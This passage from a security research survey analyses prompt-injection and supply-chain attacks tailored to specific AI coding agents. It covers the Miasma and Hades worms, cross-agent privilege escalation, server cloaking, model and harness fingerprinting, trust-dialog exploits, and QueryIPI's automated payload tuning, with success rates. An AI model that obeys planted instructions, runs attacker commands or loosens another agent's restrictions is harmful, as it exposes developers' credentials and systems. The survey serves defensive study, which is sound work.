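A payload can target a particular agent without being a prompt injection. The attacker wrote each of Miasma's three agent files for one product, but only the Cursor file contained text addressed to a model. All three started the same credential stealer. AgentHopper also used different branches to start one program, but a model had to choose the branch and carry it out every time.

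This also affects any estimate of success. A hook runs without the model's compliance, so *c* drops out of the formula. For the Cursor rule, *c* remains, and no published analysis reports how often Cursor's models followed Miasma's text. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' test of poisoned rule files, but it used different payloads and older models, so its success rates only make it plausible that a rule file could work often.

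### How far Miasma spread

SafeDep first searched GitHub around 5 June for repositories containing both the Claude Code hook and the Gemini CLI hook. It found 123 across dozens of accounts. The real number was higher, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch and skips large files. The malicious program was too large to appear in the search, so SafeDep could find infections only through the short files that launched it.

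On 11 June it checked the same 123 repositories again. The program was still present in 86, the owners had cleaned 21, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. A new search found more infections, and the total across both searches was coincidentally also 123. This second set covered 56 accounts and 665 branches. It included a Nigerian bank's website, a cryptocurrency exchange and students' coursework from the University of Chile.

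Some owners cleaned only the default branch and thought they had removed the worm. The maintainers of MeterSphere's helm-chart project did this on 8 June, and three days later the worm was still on three other branches.

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that on 5 June GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds, after a malicious commit to one of them, Azure/durabletask. Kurmi shows the planted files only in that repository. SafeDep's list of infected projects adds one more of the 73, Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning. The figure of 73 attracted the most attention. Fogel writes, less precisely, that the worm "reached" all 73 repositories, and other accounts use similar words.

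The commit to Azure/durabletask was described as a change to program code, but it only added five files: the program and its launchers for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. The attacker backdated the commit to March 2020 and used a real contributor's account, which had already been used in May to upload malicious versions of the project's Python package.

What happened in the other disabled repositories is less clear. OpenSourceMalware, which first published the list in *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, called the connection to the worm circumstantial and thought GitHub had selected repositories by organisation and ownership. Kurmi checked 16 similar Azure repositories and found them still available, so GitHub had not disabled everything related. A Microsoft spokesperson told Expert Insights (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026) that the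 company had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content, had restored them all after review, and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them.

The public evidence therefore shows planted files in two Microsoft repositories and a precautionary shutdown of 73. The shutdown also stopped automated deployments at other companies, because one of the disabled projects was a tool they use to deploy their software to Azure.

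Repository counts are also a poor measure of how many computers ran the program, and they don't show which file started it. Fogel found about 88 encrypted collections of stolen credentials in two compromised accounts, so the campaign succeeded against some victims. But it also spread through poisoned packages, and a collection of stolen credentials doesn't show whether the victim used Claude Code, Cursor or no agent at all. Nobody has published a success rate for each product.

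### Hades and selection by a running program

Five days after the first commits to Florescu's projects, the campaign turned to Python. StepSecurity named this version Hades and first identified it on 8 June in ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs. It lists 29 affected packages, many of them tools for biology. The names Miasma and Hades overlap in some reports, and Fogel's article about Hades uses Florescu's repositories as its main example. A table by the security company Zscaler distinguishes the waves by their triggers. The GitHub wave was triggered when a developer opened a folder or started an agent, while Hades was triggered when Python started or, according to StepSecurity, when a program imported the package.

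Hades therefore did not need an agent to get onto a computer. Once running, it searched folders for the rule files and settings of 14 AI agents and related systems. StepSecurity's list includes Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot, Cline, Aider and Amazon Q. Hades added instructions for the model or a hook for the harness to the files it found, so that the agent would restart the malware the next time someone used the agent on that project. According to Fogel, the files for Claude Code and VS Code ran code directly, while those for Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot and Aider relied on the model to follow instructions.

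An ordinary program now chooses the payload based on what it finds on the computer. The commits to Florescu's projects contained files for every supported product, whether or not anyone on the project used it. A program that checks first can instead alter the files a team already has. This should make the change less conspicuous, since a new Cursor folder might prompt questions in a project whose developers all use Claude Code. StepSecurity does not report how many of the 14 integrations worked in practice.

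Malware that can already run its own commands can still benefit from changing a coding agent's settings. If the developer removes the malware but overlooks the changed settings, the agent starts it again. The malware can also reach colleagues through shared project files. Fogel describes how the worm used stolen GitHub tokens to commit the settings files to every repository the victim could change. Any developer who then opened one of those projects in an agent could be infected too.

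Hades also contained text intended to mislead AI systems that examine suspicious code. The greatest danger during cleanup was a background service that deleted the user's files if it found that the stolen GitHub token no longer worked. Fogel therefore advises disconnecting an affected computer from the network and removing this service before revoking the token.

#### Installed programs

A running program can also look for agents installed on the computer and use them directly. The best-known example is the attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, in August 2025. According to SafeDep, the malware used the victim's own command-line versions of Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini to search for secrets. The attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories.

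SafeDep contrasts the Nx malware, which used agents to find credentials, with Miasma, which used them to launch a program that found the credentials itself. The Nx case also isn't indirect prompt injection, because the malware started the agent and gave it the task directly, much as a user would. Ignoring every instruction in files would therefore not stop this attack, although a model might still refuse to collect passwords.

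#### Variables in the shell

An agent's files or installed program may be present when the agent is not in use. For example, a developer may have three agents installed but run a script by hand. Some harnesses leave a more direct sign by setting an environment variable, a named value that a program passes to the commands it starts. A script that finds this variable is probably running inside a particular product.

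A build tool can legitimately use the feature to print shorter output when an agent is reading it, or to skip questions that only a person could answer. An attacker could use the same value to run one action under Claude Code, another under Gemini CLI and nothing when a person runs the script. But the value can identify the wrong agent when one agent starts another, because the inner agent's commands may inherit the outer agent's variable.

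StepSecurity's account of Hades describes a search for files, not for such variables. A malicious script could easily use shell variables to select a payload, but the account doesn't document this as part of these attacks.

### One agent that changes another's settings

Instead of running a program to alter an agent's settings, an attacker can get a second agent to alter them. Many developers use several agents on one project, perhaps one to write code and another to review it. In September 2025, Johann Rehberger described on Embrace The Red how a hijacked agent can weaken another agent on the same project, and called this cross-agent privilege escalation.

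His demonstration used GitHub Copilot and Claude Code:

1. Copilot reads planted instructions and follows them.
2. It adds a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. It can also change the instructions in CLAUDE.md.
3. The developer later opens Claude Code, which loads the altered configuration and runs the attacker's code.

Rehberger adds that Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings in return. He reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to need an immediate fix.

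The attack works because the vendors' earlier fixes only stopped an agent from changing its own settings without permission. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, observes that running several agents together brings the vulnerability back. Copilot's harness could treat a Claude Code settings file like any other file in the project.

Kaplan tested the idea with Claude Code and Codex in March 2026. At that time, Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default but often asked for approval, while Codex ran in a sandbox and wrote freely inside the project. The model or the sandbox generally stopped each agent from loosening its own restrictions, but each would loosen the other's. The agents tended to recognise the attack when Kaplan put the instructions for both in a single text, but they followed the instructions when each agent received its own separately.

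This result supports the suspicion that a list of instructions for competing products is easy to recognize as an attack. It comes from one researcher, who reports no success rates and tested versions that are now more than six months old. Still, it suggests a second advantage of separate files. Besides removing the need for a model to identify itself, they keep each model from seeing the attacker's instructions for the others.

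Kaplan compares the method to an older attack on Windows. A program with few permissions changes a script that PowerShell, a Windows command tool, loads at startup. Nothing happens until someone starts PowerShell as an administrator, which runs the script with the administrator's powers. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. With coding agents, the more powerful context may have a weaker sandbox, fewer approval requests or access to more of the computer.

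A sandbox around the first agent may not prevent this. Sandboxes commonly protect an agent's own settings but leave the rest of the project writable, because the agent needs to edit project files. If the second agent's settings are inside the sandbox, the first agent can change them without leaving it. By the time the second agent loads those settings, the planted instruction may no longer be in any model's context, and the second agent's harness reads only a settings file that specifies broader permissions.

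The attack works only on developers who use both products on the same project, and only if the second harness accepts settings from the project folder. Administrators can override some of these settings centrally. Whether the second stage counts as prompt injection depends on which file the first agent changes. An altered CLAUDE.md works only if Claude Code's model follows the injected instructions, but a malicious tool server in Claude Code's configuration can run as soon as the harness starts it.

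## Remote servers that identify an agent before answering it

A project that contains separate files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor exposes all of them to every visitor. An attacker who runs a web page or an MCP server can instead identify each agent that connects and send it only the payload for that product. Security researchers use the term cloaking for serving different content to different visitors at the same address. The technique is older than AI agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes its use in manipulating search rankings and in phishing, where a site shows security scanners a harmless page and its intended victims the phishing page.

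Against a coding agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent requests a page or calls an outside tool. The developer may have asked about a library, or a README may have linked to its documentation.
2. The server compares the request with what it knows about different agents.
3. It returns either an ordinary answer or one that contains the payload for that agent.
4. The harness adds the answer to the context, and the model then follows the planted instructions or doesn't.

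In the formula *s* = *r* × *c* × *h*, *r* is now the probability that the server recognises its target. As with separate files, the model never receives a list of instructions for rival products. The attacker can also rewrite the payload after a vendor's patch without changing anyone's project. However, the server can identify the agent only from what the agent sends, which may be a single short request.

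### Identity that the client declares

Declared identity is how the client's software identifies itself. Inferred identity is the server's estimate based on the client's behaviour, such as how long it pauses, the order of its actions or the wording of its requests.

On the web, an agent usually identifies itself through the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the program sending it. Zychlinski points out that some companies, including OpenAI, publish details that let sites recognise their agents. Site owners may use this information for legitimate reasons, such as blocking certain agents or sending them a simpler page.

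The User-Agent header names the program that sent the request, which isn't always the agent. Some harnesses have their own tool for fetching pages, and Pasquini and colleagues list its User-Agent among the marks that distinguish one harness from another. If the model instead downloads the page with a general-purpose program in the shell, the header normally names that program, which any developer or script might also use.

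The table draws on that list and on the fingerprinting studies described below.

| What the server sees | Declared or inferred | What it mainly reveals | When the server has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent header | Declared | The program that fetched the page | First request |
| Name and version of the MCP client | Declared | The product | First request, if the client sends them |
| Optional MCP features the client supports | Declared | The harness, roughly | First request |
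| Network address | Inferred | A company or data centre | First request |
| How long the client waits for a slow answer | Inferred | The harness | After one slow answer |
| Whether requests overlap or arrive one by one | Inferred | The harness | After several requests |
| Clicks, scrolling and pauses | Inferred | The model, if the harness is known | After dozens of actions |
| Wording of text that the agent writes | Inferred | The model | After some written text |

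### What an MCP client must declare

MCP servers used to receive the name of every compliant client before describing any tools to it. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required a client to open each connection with a message giving its name and version, the protocol version and its capabilities (the optional features it supports).

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed this opening exchange. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients "SHOULD" now identify themselves on each request, which in a specification is a recommendation, not a requirement. *Protocol surface*, a glossary of the protocol by the API management company Zuplo, lists only two items that every request must carry: the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server must reject a request that lacks either, but a client may leave out its name.

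In its announcement of the revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes each request as carrying the client's identity but does not mention that including it is optional. Many clients will probably include it, which would help a malicious server slightly because the name would arrive with every call instead of once per connection. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains that each request is now independent of the others, so a server can identify the client from any one of them without remembering earlier ones.

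Zuplo describes the client's name as self-reported and unverified, and warns against basing security decisions on it. Following this advice can help an honest server avoid giving a trusted client's privileges to an impostor, but it doesn't protect the client from a malicious server. An attacker can still use the name to target particular agents, because it only has to be right most of the time and ordinary developers have little reason to falsify it.

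The name identifies the product rather than the model. When a developer installs an MCP server in a coding agent, the harness fills in the name, so the name doesn't depend on whether the model can correctly identify itself.

The new revision forbids servers from varying their list of tools between connections, but this doesn't prevent cloaking. A malicious server can break the rule, or it can keep the list the same and put the payload in the result of a tool call, where nobody expects two clients to get the same text.

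### The parallel-poisoned web

Zychlinski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, proposed cloaking as an attack on AI agents in 2025. In his design, a script on the server looks for signs that a visitor is an agent, such as the traces that browser automation software often leaves, a data centre's network address, an odd screen size or a form filled in instantly. Visitors that are very likely to be agents get a different version of the page, while people, known search engines and visitors the script can't classify get the ordinary one. To a person, the agents' version may look identical to the ordinary page but contain hidden instructions, or it may be an entirely different page. Zychlinski adds that the instructions could also tell the agent to finish the user's task, so that the user gets a plausible answer and suspects nothing.

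Zychlinski tested a simpler version on an internal website that offered API documentation. The page showed the documentation to human visitors, but told agents to authenticate with a secret stored on the developer's machine before showing it to them. It also explained how to look up the secret, which he concedes made it more suspicious. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases when he tried it on Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

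The paper doesn't give the number of attempts or the signs the script used to recognise Cursor. The server was also on an internal site, which gets far fewer kinds of visitor than a public one. Still, the test shows that a coding agent could accept a cloaked page as a normal obstacle to reaching the documentation, at least with models from 2025.

Zychlinski's experiment doesn't show that a server can tell Cursor from Claude Code, because the script only separated agents from people and gave every agent the same page. The attack didn't need tailoring, since one page worked on models from three companies. Zychlinski mentions that an attacker could identify the model and then choose an attack that exploits its known weaknesses, but he didn't test this.

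Zychlinski's paper and the three fingerprinting studies discussed below document no real website or MCP server that sent different payloads to different coding agents. Miasma and Hades did give coding agents different payloads in real attacks, but they used files on the developer's machine. The paper and the studies were experiments, not surveys of the web, so they are weak evidence that no remote server has done this. Zychlinski lists a large-scale search for cloaking aimed at agents as future work, and such a search would have to get around the cloaking to find anything.

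### Fingerprinting a model by asking it questions

If a client declares nothing useful, the server has to fingerprint it. Early work fingerprinted language models by asking them questions. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends eight chosen questions to an application and compares the answers with those of known models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of over 95% for LLMmap across 42 model versions.

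A malicious web page can't query a visiting agent directly, the way LLMmap queries a model. It can plant questions in its text, but then the fingerprinting itself depends on a successful prompt injection.

The method is also much less accurate through a coding harness, which adds its own instructions and tools to the tester's questions. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran LLMmap on 24 models in three coding harnesses. It identified the right model in 45% to 57% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing.

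### Browser agents and their habits

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a website could identify a model without asking it anything. They added a small tracking script to pages on Wikipedia and Amazon to record what agents did there. Each of 14 models attempted 1,050 tasks, such as answering a question that required several Wikipedia articles or finding a product that matched a description. All the models used the same browser harness, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and carries out its clicks and keystrokes.

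From each session, the researchers calculated 41 measurements, including the average pause between actions, the depth of scrolling and the spread of clicks across the screen. They then trained a classifier to name the model. They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it) with recall *R* (the share of that model's sessions that the classifier found):

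*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The study's headline score of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 97% on another set. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. The most useful clues were about timing, particularly how much an agent's pauses varied.

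#### A different harness

The fingerprint depends on both the model and the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored between 0.80 and 0.83. When they were trained on one harness and tested on the other, scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would give about 0.17. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

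An attacker therefore needs examples from every harness that is likely to visit. The examples should also come from the website where the classifier will be used, since a classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 30% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 26% on Wikipedia. This is less of an obstacle, because attackers can run agents on their own sites. The researchers needed about three days to collect all their sessions and spent $2,890 on the models they used through paid services. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds.

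#### Random delays

The classifier relies heavily on timing, and its scores dropped sharply as random delays between an agent's actions grew longer. After retraining on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its performance by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they pressed. Putting a fixed browsing procedure in the prompt had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. These disguises therefore work mainly against an attacker who hasn't trained a classifier on them.

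#### Visitors the classifier doesn't know

All these scores come from tests in which the classifier had been trained on every model it saw, but a public website may also be visited by models outside the training set. Lugoloobi and colleagues also left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could recognise its sessions as unfamiliar. It usually did better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable, and they call this an open challenge. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

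The study also assumes that the site has already separated agents from people. Its 14 classes are models rather than products, so an attacker who identified the model perfectly would still need to find out which harness was running it. FP-Agent, a separate project that Lugoloobi and colleagues cite, comes closer to identifying the harness. It distinguished seven browsing agents by their behaviour on the page and their browser characteristics.

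### LIDAR and the habits of coding agents

Wang and colleagues fingerprinted coding agents for a different purpose, to check whether a provider is serving the model a developer paid for. Developers can't check this directly. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent a few small programming tasks and compares its behaviour with recordings of known models.

The tasks come in three pairs. In the first pair, the agent fixes a simple bug, and only one version of the task tells it to run the tests. In the second, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error. In the third, the project's tests either agree with the developer's instructions or contradict them. Models handle these tasks differently. When asked to fix a function that mishandled blank text, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked at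 related code and tests and then ran the tests.

LIDAR turns the six recordings into 272 measurements of behaviour, leaving out response times. Wang and colleagues tested it with 24 models in three open-source harnesses:

| Harness | Correct model out of 24 | Known models correctly identified when strangers were included | Strangers mistaken for known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
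| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

For the last two columns, the researchers gave recordings of only 16 models to LIDAR and tested it on four models it had no recordings of. Weighting the two error rates equally gives an accuracy of about 80%. This is much lower than in the first column, and the harder test is closer to what a public server would face.

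The study is good evidence that models keep recognisable habits inside a coding harness. But the tester chose the tasks, controlled the files and tests, and recorded every command and edit on the developer's machine. The full reference set required 90 task runs for each model in each harness. The tester also has to know the harness in advance to use LIDAR, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on an unknown one.

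### Shibboleth and what a server can see

Shibboleth, a system of decoy services by Pasquini and colleagues, comes much closer to the position of a malicious server. The roles are reversed from a prompt injection attack, because the defender runs the server. But in both cases the server has only the information that reaches it, and someone other than its operator has given the agent its task.

Agents often gave the decoys several names for their models, so Pasquini and colleagues took the first properly formed name that wasn't a placeholder or the name of a retired model that agents often claim to be. This rule picked the right name in 89% of runs.

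When no usable name appeared, the researchers used the agent's writing to identify its model. The decoys required short documents, such as a log entry or a plan for reversing a change, before releasing any credentials. A classifier compared short sequences of characters in these texts with samples from the 15 models in the study. It identified the right model from writing alone in only 36% to 54% of runs. Using names and writing together raised accuracy to 90% to 92% on the two decoys that collected both, and the result held up in tests on a harness or a type of task left out of training.

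Identification relied mostly on the names the agents declared. Their writing was a less accurate clue under normal conditions but much harder to fake. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of the writing classifier fell only from 81% to 77%.

For an attack on coding agents, the more relevant result concerns the harness. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that distinguished Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code from three kinds of behaviour:

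- Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and keys before the model reads them. If the agent later sends back a shortened credential, the server can tell which harness shortened it.
- Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow command. The server can delay an answer and note when the client gives up or starts doing something else.
- When a model asks for several actions at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one after another.

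The decoy identified the harness in 92% of all runs and 96% of Claude Code runs. The researchers didn't have to train a classifier, because they wrote the rules from default settings in the source code of about twenty harnesses, then checked them against new runs. The model can make the harness harder to identify, for instance by setting its own time limit or requesting only one action at a time. Claude Code also ran only with Claude Opus 5, and no other harness used that model, so some of the behavior attributed to Claude Code may have come from the model.

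### What carries over to coding agents

A coding agent that looks up documentation behaves very differently from the browser agents that Lugoloobi and colleagues studied. It may fetch the page's text with one request and never click, scroll or run the tracking script. Even an agent that uses a browser is hard to identify from a short visit. In their study, the average score was 0.12 after five recorded events, barely above chance, and rose to 0.27 after ten, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. The results would apply more directly to a coding agent that operates a browser on the attacker's site for a long time, perhaps to test a web application.

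LIDAR's results carry over even less directly, although it is the only one of the three studies to examine coding agents doing ordinary programming work. A remote server can't observe the edits and test runs that LIDAR measures, and it can't compensate by finding one especially revealing habit. When Wang and colleagues grouped measurements that captured the same behaviour, the most informative group typically supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence behind a correct answer. Reaching 80% took about 25 groups in OpenCode and 31 in OpenHands.

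An MCP server that a developer has installed gives an attacker a better chance to identify the agent than a web page does. The agent may call the server many times in a session, often with text that the model has written, and the server can control how quickly it answers. An attacker could have it return normal results at first and send the payload only once they were reasonably sure of the target. Shibboleth suggests that this is feasible, but its agents had a strong reason to persist because they were trying to get credentials. They typically sent a name eight times in a run. A developer's agent that was only looking something up might give up or report an error after the first strange refusal.

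The decoys also relied on parts of MCP that are being phased out. One decoy requested the model's name in the opening exchange, inside a field for a feature called sampling, which lets a server run a model through the client. The July 2026 revision removed the exchange and deprecated sampling, although Zuplo expects the feature to remain in the specification until at least July 2027. An attacker could adapt the idea, but Pasquini and colleagues' success rates might not hold under the new revision.

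The MCP client name is usually enough to target a payload that depends on one product's settings. Most of the fingerprinting research matters only for payloads written for a particular model, and a short exchange reveals little about the model. A server would probably read the declared name first and try to infer the model only if that made a real difference to the attack.

### A thousand visits

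Even a fairly accurate server will send some payloads to the wrong visitors. In a hypothetical case, a page receives 1,000 visits, 50 of them from the agent the attacker is targeting. If the server recognises 90% of those 50 visits and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950, it will send the payload to the target 45 times and to other visitors 19 times.

| | Target agent | Other visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
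| Receives the payload | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Receives the ordinary page | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

With an error rate of 2% over 950 visits, 19 of the 64 payloads, or 30%, go to the wrong visitors. The F1 score is 79%, about the same as the best average that Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained for their 14 models.

The result depends heavily on how common the target is. If *p* is its share of visits, *t* the share of target visits that the server recognises and *f* the share of other visits that it wrongly flags, the proportion of payloads that reach the right agent is

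*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the numbers above, 70% of the visitors that receive a payload are targets. If only 5 visits in 1,000 came from the target, the same server would send payloads to about 4 or 5 targets and 20 other visitors, so 18% of recipients would be targets. A server therefore needs a much lower error rate to identify a rare agent than a popular one.

Cloaking doesn't by itself increase the number of successful attacks on the target. Suppose that 50 of a page's 1,000 visitors are targets, the model follows the payload half the time, and the harness allows the action in 80% of those cases. A page that showed the payload to everyone would succeed against 20 targets. A cloaked page would succeed against 18, because the server fails to recognise five of the 50. But the attacker would show the payload to only 64 visitors instead of 1,000, and could show the others something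 else.

A reliable declaration by the client improves this trade-off more than a slightly better classifier would. If the server identifies the target by its MCP client name and no other product uses that name, *f* is zero, so no payload reaches the wrong product. The server misses only the targets whose clients omit the name or give a false one.

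## What is fitted to each agent and how much it adds

Identifying an agent helps an attacker only if a payload written for that agent succeeds more often than a generic one. In the formula *s* = *r* × *c* × *h*, fitting the payload to the agent can raise *c*, the probability that the model follows the instruction, or *h*, the probability that the harness allows the action. The gain is hard to measure because most published tests change the attack, the model and the product at the same time.

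### What differs between agents

| What differs | What an attacker can match | Probability it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions of tools | The product's own name for the tool that runs commands | *c* |
| System prompt | The product's vocabulary, format and stated rules | *c* |
| The model's resistance | Wording that a particular model tends to follow | *c* |
| Default permissions | Actions that the product allows without asking | *h* |
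| Trust dialog | Files that take effect once the developer trusts a folder | *h* |
| Settings the agent can write | A setting that loosens the product's restrictions | *h* |

Fitting an attack to a particular agent can take only small changes. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, attacked Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae through a malicious tool server. All six agents have a tool for running commands, but its name varies. They used one template for all six and changed the tool's name, the formatting and any phrasing that made a particular agent refuse.

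System prompts may also contain rules about commands. Xie and colleagues found explicit restrictions in the prompts of Trae and Cline but nothing comparable in Cursor's. Such rules are less reliable than permissions that the harness enforces, because everything else in the context can also influence whether the model follows them.

An agent's default permissions affect which attacks can reach it. According to OpenAI's documentation, web search in Codex normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without fetching the live page. A cloaked website could not identify the developer's agent through this tool because the agent would not visit the site. If the developer gives Codex full access to the computer, the default changes to live results. The security company Backslash Security also found that some of Codex's safeguards depended on the mode it was running in, although a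 patch has since stopped the payload the company used.

Some safety checks can block a command, while others only advise the model. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests on an older version of Claude Code, a second model flagged the attacker's command as unsafe, but the main model ran it anyway. Two products advertised as having a safety check can therefore have very different values of *h*.

Settings are the hardest part of a payload to share between products, as AgentHopper's separate branches illustrate.

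### Trust dialogs in four command-line agents

Many agents ask whether to trust a folder when a developer first opens it. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, compares this step in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, a project can include a file that defines an MCP server. If the developer trusts the folder, the harness can start that server on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions.

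As with Miasma's session-start hooks, the model plays no part, so *c* drops out of the formula. The attack succeeds if the developer accepts the dialog, and all four products offer trust as the default answer. The wording differs, as Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes:

| Agent | What the trust dialog tells the developer about MCP servers |
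|---|---|
| Claude Code, version 2.1 and later | Nothing |
| Gemini CLI | Lists the project's servers by name |
| Cursor CLI | Mentions MCP in general terms |
| Copilot CLI | Nothing |

An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog included a warning that the project could run code through MCP and an option to trust the folder with MCP disabled. Anthropic removed both. It declined Adversa AI's report on the grounds that a developer who trusts a folder has consented to everything in it. Adversa AI accepts that trust marks the boundary but argues that the dialog gives developers too little information about what they are accepting.

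An attacker gains little by fitting a payload to these dialogs, because all four lead to the same result. A careful developer can inspect Gemini CLI's list, but the attacker chooses the server's name and can pick an ordinary one. Help Net Security does not report how often developers decline, so the effect of the wording on *h* is unknown.

Where the agent runs can matter more than which agent it is. When Claude Code runs on a build server through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, it shows no trust dialog because nobody is there to answer it. An outside contributor could put the server definition in a pull request, and the program would start as soon as Claude Code ran on the proposed changes. The program could then read any credentials available to that build.

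Two later reports examine what happens after the developer gives approval. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI for letting trust persist after a single approval. OpenAI closed Mindgard's report as informational, and Google classed the behaviour as intended. Datadog Security Labs tested Codex and Claude Code and found that only one of the startup routes it compared led to a second review before the first prompt. The products use different dialogs and file formats, but their designers made similar decisions about trust.

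### Using an agent's own prompt to fit a payload

The best evidence that fitting can raise *c* comes from *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automated search for tool descriptions that would make an agent run a chosen command in response to any request. A tool description competes for the model's attention with the system prompt, the request and the descriptions of other tools.

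QueryIPI works by trial and error:

1. A language model reads the target's internal prompt, which consists of the system prompt and the tool definitions, and drafts descriptions that resemble those of the product's own tools.
2. The researchers add each draft to a copy of the agent and send the copy a few ordinary requests.
3. Another model scores each response from 0, if it has nothing to do with the attacker's command, to 100, if it carries the command out.
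4. The first model compares the failures with the internal prompt and revises the best draft.

The search looks for the description *d* with the highest total score over *K* training requests:

total(*d*) = score(*q*₁, *d*) + score(*q*₂, *d*) + … + score(*q*ₖ, *d*), where *k* = *K*.

With more training requests, the search is less likely to settle on a description that works for only one kind of request. The model that writes the drafts also doesn't see the requests, which makes it less likely to tailor the text to them.

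An attacker can often obtain the internal prompt, because every copy of a given version normally contains the same one. In the tool-invocation study, Xie and colleagues extracted internal instructions from their own copies of every product they tested with Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4. With GPT-5, they succeeded only on Cline. Collections of leaked prompts are also public.

#### Five simulated agents

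Graphical editors are hard to test automatically, so QueryIPI simulates Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf by giving Claude Sonnet 4 each product's leaked prompt and tool definitions. It tests ten commands, each with ten requests drawn from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The simulated agents had the products' prompts but not their working harnesses, and the researchers judged only the first response to each request. The success rates therefore measure whether the model tried to run the command (*c*), not whether the real product would have allowed it (*h*).

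The first three columns of figures compare searches that used two training requests. The last used eight.

| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt | Exact prompt, eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% | 95% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% | 73% |
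| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% | 87% |

Knowing the internal prompt raised the average success rate by about 50 percentage points. A related prompt worked as well on average as the exact one, so a vendor would gain little protection by slightly revising its prompt after a leak. The benefit varied widely by agent. QueryIPI found descriptions that worked against Cline without knowing Cline's prompt, but it almost never succeeded against Trae or Windsurf without knowing theirs.

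These figures show how much knowing the prompt adds, which is only part of what fitting the attack to an agent adds. Even without the prompt, the search could test its drafts on the target agent and improve them, so the 20% isn't the success rate of a generic payload. Running the description found for one agent on the other four would be a more direct test, but Xie and colleagues don't report doing this.

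#### From simulation to real products

The descriptions' average success rate fell from 87% in simulations to 50% on the actual products. It was 72% on Trae, 63% on Cursor and 41% on Copilot. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the vendors' undisclosed defences and to other differences between the simulations and the products.

The QueryIPI paper compares its method with a handwritten description from earlier work by several of the same researchers. The handwritten description averaged 50% in the simulations but only 2% on the real products. Because this compares an automated search with one person's attempt at writing a payload, it doesn't show that fitting a payload to an agent raises its success rate from 2% to 50%.

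The descriptions were also fitted to the model. When the researchers kept the simulated products but replaced Claude Sonnet 4, the average success rate fell to 40% with GPT-5, 21% with Grok 4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate of the Copilot description fell from 85% to almost zero with every other model, while the Cline description still worked in 95% of tests with GPT-5.

An attacker who knows only the product, for example from its MCP client name, could therefore send a description that does not work against the model the developer selected. The tests cover only models from 2025.

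### The same attack in different products

Which product is attacked can make a large difference even when the attacker doesn't tailor the attack to it. The poisoned rule files described earlier came from AIShellJack, a testing framework with 314 payloads that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented in *Your AI, My Shell*. They tried the same payloads on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using the same two models and one TypeScript project.

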